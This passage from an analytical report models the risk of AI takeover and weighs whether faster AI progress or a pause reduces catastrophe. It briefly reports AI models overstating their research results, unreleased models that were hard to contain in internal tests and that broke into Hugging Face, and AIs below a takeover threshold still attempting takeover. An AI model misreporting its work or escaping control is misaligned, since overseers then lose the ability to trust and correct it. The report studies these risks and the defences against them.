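Both periods follow from a simple extrapolation in which AI labour doubles about every five months. If it doubled every three months, the periods would shrink to about ten and three months. The model doesn't predict that growth, so its calendar dates are less informative than the ratios.

It also rests on strong assumptions:

- Human labour stays constant.
- Leakage happens at a constant rate.
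- Apart from leakage, the two pools are equally good at reproducing themselves in the central case.
- All misbehaviour tends to spread to later models.

EleutherAI says the last assumption is false today but expects it to become more accurate. If only some misbehaviour spreads, the model is too pessimistic. The model could also be too optimistic, because it treats all uncooperative AI as the same, whereas the varieties that spread best might come to dominate. EleutherAI describes the model as a proof of concept, less rigorous than typical academic work, and warns against reading it as a forecast of one likely path.

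The model contains no takeover threshold, and an uncooperative share of 20% is not a takeover. The model is still relevant to the threshold because defenders gain from adopting AI only if the AI does what they want. It also shows that a smooth change may be sudden in practice, since a five-month slide is fast for an organisation that takes a year to change its security.

### Whether a jump has begun

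AI agents are much better at some AI research tasks than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) notes that OpenAI still describes humans as central to AI development.

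AI's weak areas limit the overall speed of research. If AI did 46% of a researcher's work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the researcher would finish less than twice as fast. But OpenAI's figure covers only tasks of a certain length that researchers chose to give to agents, not all research work, so the true effect could be larger or smaller.

Epoch AI ran a harder test of whether AI could invent a new training method. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, chose a recently published technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They asked models that had never seen the paper to find an equally good improvement. The experiments used thousands of dollars of computing time, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models also overstated their results.

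One technique is a small sample, and both companies have since released stronger models. The result is still some evidence that publicly available AI could not yet run the whole research process. The exaggeration matters for Cotra's plan, which depends on people being able to trust what AI tells them about its work. But even AI that invents nothing can speed up research a great deal by writing code and running experiments for the people who invent new techniques.

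The best evidence for a jump comes from METR, which recently investigated how much AI is accelerating research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to three times. METR found that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, attributes almost all of it to AI. Linch also points out that research is only one input to progress, alongside computing power and data, and that the easiest ideas come first, so for overall progress to double, AI must have sped up research itself by much more than that.

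Anthropic meets its formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" if it sees or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already met it. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

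Like the smaller speed-up considered earlier, a single doubling of the pace would not open a danger window if pass-through is full. With a one-year lag, it would leave AI six doublings below the bar instead of eight. A pace that keeps doubling is far more dangerous. If AI gained four doublings over the coming year, eight in the second and 16 in the third, a window would open about three months into the third year. If the pace doubled every six months, a window would open after about 16 months.

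The sceptics think such extrapolations start from the wrong measure. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also tested AI 2027 against the task lengths of 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The scenario's figures were 111 and 114 times higher. The gap was widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario or METR's trend would predict. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

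METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic doubled rests at least partly on that same index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Both sides could therefore be right, since scores may be rising twice as fast as before while performance on messy work improves more slowly. As with METR's task lengths, such a gap would be more reassuring about how close AI is to the bar than about how fast it is getting there.

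The evidence therefore suggests that progress is accelerating, but much less sharply than in these examples. Some people inside the companies are worried enough to want a slowdown. When OpenAI described its progress in automating research in September, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to set mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

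### Models that companies keep to themselves

Public models may not show how capable the most advanced models have become. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that the models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer think the companies can release them safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want to stop training new models.

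The sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" isn't a measurement. But there is public evidence of a gap, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and unreleased models breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mills also reports that the internal models have not yet surpassed people in virtually every field.

Holding a model back also keeps it from defenders, so a six-month hold adds six months to the adoption lag. That puts defenders one doubling further behind at two doublings a year, and four further behind at eight. Some employees are now debating whether to keep all future frontier models internal, which would make the delay permanent unless the companies gave selected defenders access or used the models to strengthen outside systems.

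Secrecy does not stop a misaligned model from attacking its developer. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

An unreleased model can also help its developer build the next one, so a jump could begin before outsiders see any sign of it. This would defeat the part of Cotra's plan that relies on people noticing. In the 2025 interview, she proposed that companies publish their best internal test scores every three months, even if they had released nothing. She also proposed that they report their most worrying safety incidents and how many changes to their code were both written and reviewed mostly by AI. The last figure would show how much authority people had handed over to AI.

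Cotra didn't think test scores alone would make anyone sound the alarm, because models soon get full marks on each test and researchers then write a harder one. A company making discoveries faster than before would be a clearer sign, though a late one. She wanted the information to be public, since a small government office might not interpret it quickly enough or persuade others to act. Companies already publish some test scores, but their rate of discovery is much more sensitive, because a fast rate would encourage competitors to copy them and a slow one would worry investors.

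## Adding up risk over time

To estimate the overall chance of catastrophe, forecasters have to add up the risk from each year, so the length of a dangerous period matters as much as how dangerous each year is. Knowing when takeover becomes feasible isn't enough to estimate how likely it is.

### Hazard rates

The hazard rate, h, is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. The chance of surviving for T years is

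S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt).

The integral is called the cumulative hazard, and it equals the area under a graph of the hazard rate. If the rate is constant, the cumulative hazard is the rate multiplied by the number of years. A hazard of 2% a year for ten years adds up to 0.2, and so does a hazard of 10% a year for two years. Since e^(−0.2) is about 0.82, the chance of survival is about 82% in both cases, even though the hazard rate is five times as high in the second.

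Even a small hazard is eventually fatal if it stays constant. At 0.1% a year, civilisation has a 90% chance of surviving a century, a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years, and almost no chance of surviving 10,000. For civilisation to have a chance of surviving indefinitely, the hazard must fall towards zero fast enough that its sum over all future years stays finite. A hazard that shrinks in proportion to 1/t falls too slowly, because its sum grows without limit.

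### State risk and transition risk

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two sources of danger. State risk builds up with the time spent in a condition. For example, the longer humanity goes without a way to deflect asteroids, the more likely one is to hit. Transition risk, which Bostrom called step risk, comes from entering a new condition, such as by switching on an AI more capable than any before it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) compares the two to mountaineering, where each day at high altitude carries a risk and so does each stretch climbed.

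Faster AI progress shortens the dangerous period but doesn't reduce how much AI has to improve before the danger ends. Suppose AI has to improve by eight doublings. Each year until then carries a hazard of 2%, and each doubling adds 1% however quickly it comes.

| Doublings a year | Years needed | State hazard | Transition hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 21% |
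| 2 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 15% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 11% |

Doubling the speed halves the state risk and leaves the transition risk alone. Even infinite speed would leave an 8% chance of catastrophe.

Whether to hurry therefore depends on which kind of risk is larger. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a forum post about the book, Bostrom thought the state risks of the world before advanced AI were low compared with the step risk from AI itself. This was a large part of why he considered faster computer hardware progress undesirable.

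### Whether faster growth is safer

The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, put more weight on state risk. They study existential risk, the risk of human extinction or any equally complete and permanent loss, and object to earlier work that treats technological stagnation as perfectly safe. They argue that if dangerous technology already exists, further progress can make people safer, and the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

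Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) set out the mathematics in a version of the paper from a year earlier. They begin with a hazard rate δ that depends only on the level of technology, A. The cumulative hazard is then

∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA,

which is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there. If technology advances twice as fast, civilisation spends half as long at every level and the total halves. A sudden leap from one level to another cuts a slice out of the hazard curve. People living through the leap might see the annual risk go up and conclude that it was a mistake, but they would have gone through those more dangerous years anyway, as well as the ones they skipped.

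Going back in time has the opposite effect. The annual risk may have been much lower in 1924 than it is now, but a world reset to 1924 would have to go through the nuclear standoffs again. If the resets continued, one of the replays would presumably end in catastrophe.

This argument helps only if technology eventually makes the world safe. If the total hazard is infinite, catastrophe is certain at any speed, or at least a temporary acceleration can't prevent it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reason to expect safety is economic. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption is worth less to them while their lives and future are worth more, so they give up more consumption for safety. In the model, society consumes C = Ax, where x is a number between 0 and 1, and a lower x means more spending on safety or stricter bans on risky technology. The hazard rate is

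δ = δ₀ × A^α × x^β, with β greater than α.

With α = 1 and β = 2, doubling technology doubles the hazard if society spends nothing more on safety. If society holds consumption constant and spends all the growth on safety, x and the hazard both halve.

A planner who weighs consumption against survival spends nothing on safety at first, so the hazard rises. Later, the planner spends more and more on safety, and the hazard falls. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and pollution in growing economies may follow it too. The hazard falls here because people become willing to pay for safety, which is a different cause from the one in offensive-then-defensive scaling. It falls quickly enough for civilisation to survive indefinitely only if doubling consumption more than halves the value of an extra dollar, a condition Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider realistic.

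In one illustration, the hazard today is 0.1% a year, a figure that originated with the economist Nicholas Stern. The hazard peaks about 25 years from now, and civilisation has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. A sudden leap of ten years' worth of technology immediately raises the annual hazard to about 0.12%, but it also raises the long-run chance of survival by 0.7 percentage points. The direction of the effect is more informative than its size, since several inputs were chosen to make the graph clear.

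### When acceleration still adds risk

The result holds only if every technology that affects the risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which it fails. The hazard is A multiplied by a safety factor that falls as 1/(1 + t)², and technological growth can't change how fast that factor falls. If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the total hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total is infinite and survival is impossible.

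Advanced AI looks more like this example than like balanced growth. Faster progress at the frontier doesn't automatically give a water company more engineers or a country more vaccine factories. Speeding up C without speeding up D opens a danger window after a capability jump, and the paper's main result doesn't show that this is safe.

Transition risk is another exception. Speed makes no difference to the total if each new technology is equally dangerous however many arrive at once, as in the table above, but rushing may make each one more dangerous. In the earlier example, suppose each doubling adds 0.5% when AI doubles once a year, 1% when it doubles twice and 2% when it doubles four times. The chance of catastrophe is then 18% at the slowest speed, 15% at the middle one and 18% at the fastest. Risk is higher at the slowest speed because development takes more years, and at the fastest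 because each doubling is more dangerous.

The December 2025 paper reaches the same conclusion in general terms, in a passage quoted by the business newsletter 2PM in *Strategy* (2026). The safest growth rate can be finite, but it is above zero if there is any state risk. Permanent stagnation is fatal if the present is at all risky, but a temporary pause on one technology can reduce the total risk if people use the time to make the next step safer. 2PM's conclusion from the paper, that pausing merely prolongs exposure to danger, therefore doesn't follow.

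Bad policy can also reverse the result. The Kuznets curve assumes a planner who spends the right amount on safety, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite researchers who think governments spend far too little. They also warn against reading their paper as a case against regulation, because one of the main ways growth lowers risk in the model is by making regulation strict sooner.

### Thorstad's objection

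The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that humanity is in a "time of perils", a dangerous period that will give way to a very safe one. According to Harris's *Summary* (2023), Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for the idea. But he finds the original version, in Aschenbrenner's *Existential risk and growth* (2020), unconvincing because it assumes that consumption drives existential risk, while he thinks the gravest risks come from technology itself. The danger of bioterrorism, for instance, grows with people's ability to make and spread biological materials, whether or not they consume more.

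Thorstad also questions whether spending more on safety would be enough. Beyond a certain point, protecting the Earth from asteroids would require technology for deflecting them, which people could also use to steer one towards the Earth. Even if the planner's policy is right, real governments may not follow it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner say the newer model withstands the criticism, and they are partly right. In the 2024 equation, A raises the hazard directly. The argument about spending less time at each dangerous level doesn't involve consumption, so it holds even if the objection rules out the Kuznets curve.

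The problem is that, however advanced A becomes, society can still use x to bring the hazard as close to zero as it likes by giving up enough consumption. This is reasonable for a risky factory process, which a government can ban, but much less so for a pathogen recipe that anyone can download or an AI that has already escaped. For these risks β might not exceed α, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that catastrophe would then be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero. The newer version therefore corrects what drives the risk but still assumes that a rich enough society can avoid catastrophe by giving up consumption. The 2025 paper also lists technological solutions as a separate way for progress to reduce risk, but these help only if they exist and arrive in time.

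Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI will end the time of perils, for instance by managing other risks for humanity. One commenter on Harris's summary complained that this possibility is the main reason most people believe in such a period. Another thought the idea too unproven to deserve much space. If a loyal superintelligence could end most other dangers, state risk matters mainly in the years before it arrives.

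### Automated AI research in 2027, 2035 or 2045

Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* applies this kind of reasoning to AI. Forethought, a research group, calls it a rough note. It asks when efforts to make AI go well would do the most good, and compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research:

- **By the end of 2027:** the world looks much as it does now. Few governments or industries outside software have adopted AI widely, and no binding international agreements cover it. AI then improves very rapidly, mostly through better software.
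- **By the end of 2035:** AI at least as good as today's has had about a decade to spread. Governments, companies and individuals are used to it and can adopt newer systems more easily. Progress after automation is probably slower than in the 2027 case.
- **By the end of 2045:** AI has been part of the economy and society for a long time. Progress after automation is probably slower still, and people may be able to use a great deal of human-level AI labour while it is under way.

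In this report's terms, society would have had eight to 18 more years to raise the takeover threshold in the later cases. Forethought expects takeover risk to be lower in those cases for three reasons. More people and money would have gone into preventing takeover. Society would know more about computer security and other relevant subjects. And a slower takeoff would give people more time to use trusted, weaker AI to monitor stronger AI, strengthen critical systems and help with alignment research.

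One of the two considerations Forethought gives on the other side is that a longer wait means more years of exposure to other dangers. Early AI might make engineered pandemics more likely before anyone has built good defences, and great powers might go to war over who will control superintelligence. These dangers don't raise takeover risk as such, and Forethought counts them separately, but people killed by a pandemic in 2033 wouldn't benefit from safer AI in 2035.

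The other counterweight, which does concern takeover, is that later methods may be less safe than today's. Today's models learn from human writing before their developers train them to behave well, so they begin that training with a detailed understanding of what people value. An AI that had learned only by winning strategy games might be much harder to train to behave well. If superintelligence comes soon, it will probably come from today's methods, but by 2045 researchers may have switched to something worse, such as the brain-like AI that Byrnes expects. Forethought still thinks it quite likely that the overall risk is lower on longer timelines.

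These comparisons don't show that delaying AI would have the same effect. If AI research turns out to be hard, automation will come late and progress afterwards will also be slow. A law that postponed automation from 2027 to 2035 wouldn't make the research any harder. Progress might even be faster when it resumed, because companies would have had eight more years to accumulate chips. Society would still gain the extra knowledge and preparation, but perhaps not the slower takeoff.

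To see how much the other dangers matter, suppose the chance of takeover is 30% if automation comes in 2027, and each year of delay reduces that chance by a tenth of its current value. Suppose also that the risk of some other catastrophe is the same every year. The table gives the chance of avoiding both.

| Other hazards, per year | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 70% | 86% | 94% |
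| 1% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| 3% | 70% | 69% | 56% |

Defences improve equally in all three rows, with takeover risk falling to 13% by 2035 and 4.5% by 2045. Waiting until 2045 is best when background risk is low, but when it is 3% a year, even an eight-year wait is slightly too long.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes a rule from an earlier model for choosing the best launch date. People should keep waiting as long as the chance of a safe launch grows by a larger percentage each year than the annual background hazard. If that chance rises from 80% to 82% in a year, it has grown by 2.5%, so waiting that year is worthwhile when the background hazard is 1%. If it rises from 90% to 90.5%, it has grown by only about 0.6%, so waiting is not worthwhile. In the table's 1% row, the best date by this rule is about 2039.

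Besides survival, Forethought cares about how good the future would be if AI did not take over. Two of its authors estimated this separately, and both rated the 2035 case best, at 0.27 and 0.068 on a scale where 1 is the best achievable future. They worried most about a few people seizing power in the 2027 case and about the influence of authoritarian governments in the 2045 case. They added that they could easily have ranked the cases differently on another day.

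### Stronger defences, longer exposure

The same tension appears if the only danger is takeover, because AI below the threshold still has some chance of success and some AIs may try. In the earlier model, AI starts eight doublings below the threshold and gains two a year. Suppose the hazard of a successful takeover is 0.1% a year at the start and doubles each time the gap shrinks by one doubling.

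| Pass-through k | AI crosses the bar | Chance of takeover by year 4 | By year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed bar) | Year 4 | 17% | Over 99% |
| 0.5 | Year 8 | 2% | 31% |
| 1 | Never | 0.4% | 0.8% |

With k = 0.5, the bar rises every year, but so does the hazard, because AI is gaining on the bar. On any given date, people are safer than they would be with a fixed bar. But the chance of a takeover before AI crosses the bar is 31%, compared with 17% for a fixed bar, because AI spends twice as long at every distance below the rising bar, which doubles the state risk on the way up.

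With k = 1, AI never crosses the takeover threshold, but the hazard stays at 0.1% a year. Over 1,000 years, that adds up to a 63% chance of takeover. Permanent safety would require defences to improve faster than AI, or AI to become loyal enough that it stops trying to take over. These totals would be much lower if AIs below the threshold never made an attempt.

Gan works out when a period of waiting is worth its exposure. The calculation covers the 18 months in which, according to the AI Futures Project, AI might go from automating software engineering to surpassing top experts at nearly everything. The project puts the chance of catastrophe over that period at 75%. In Gan's model, safety research reduces the hazard of every later AI, and a month of waiting pays if

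m × A > w,

where m is the share of later hazard that a month's work removes, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead and w is the hazard of standing still for the month. Gan has safety research in mind, but defences that people adopt during the wait would enter the formula in the same way.

At the start, pausing for a month of ordinary safety work removes about 0.12 of cumulative hazard and adds only 0.002, because the current AI isn't yet very dangerous. By about month 16, a month's pause adds as much hazard as it removes. After that, a pause does more harm than good, because it prolongs exposure to a very dangerous AI when there is little capability growth left to make safer. A 12-month pause at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15% if the developer moves its research computing to safety. If safety work achieved nothing, the same pause would only prolong exposure to the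 current AI.

Bostrom favours a different timing for many cases, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", in which developers reach advanced AI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He considers the interests of people alive today, many of whom would die of age or disease during a long wait, which counts against delaying early. Gan finds that a later pause can also be better for survival alone, but only under certain conditions. If stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of what researchers learned early on no longer applies, the best time to begin the pause is about nine months in. Even then the gain is small, with a 27% chance of catastrophe instead of 30%.

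Gan's percentages depend on the AI Futures Project's judgments, including the 75%, and other forecasters give much lower figures. The value of m is even less certain. Nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the hazard, so Gan derived m from the project's view that a strict safety regime would reduce the risk to 40%.
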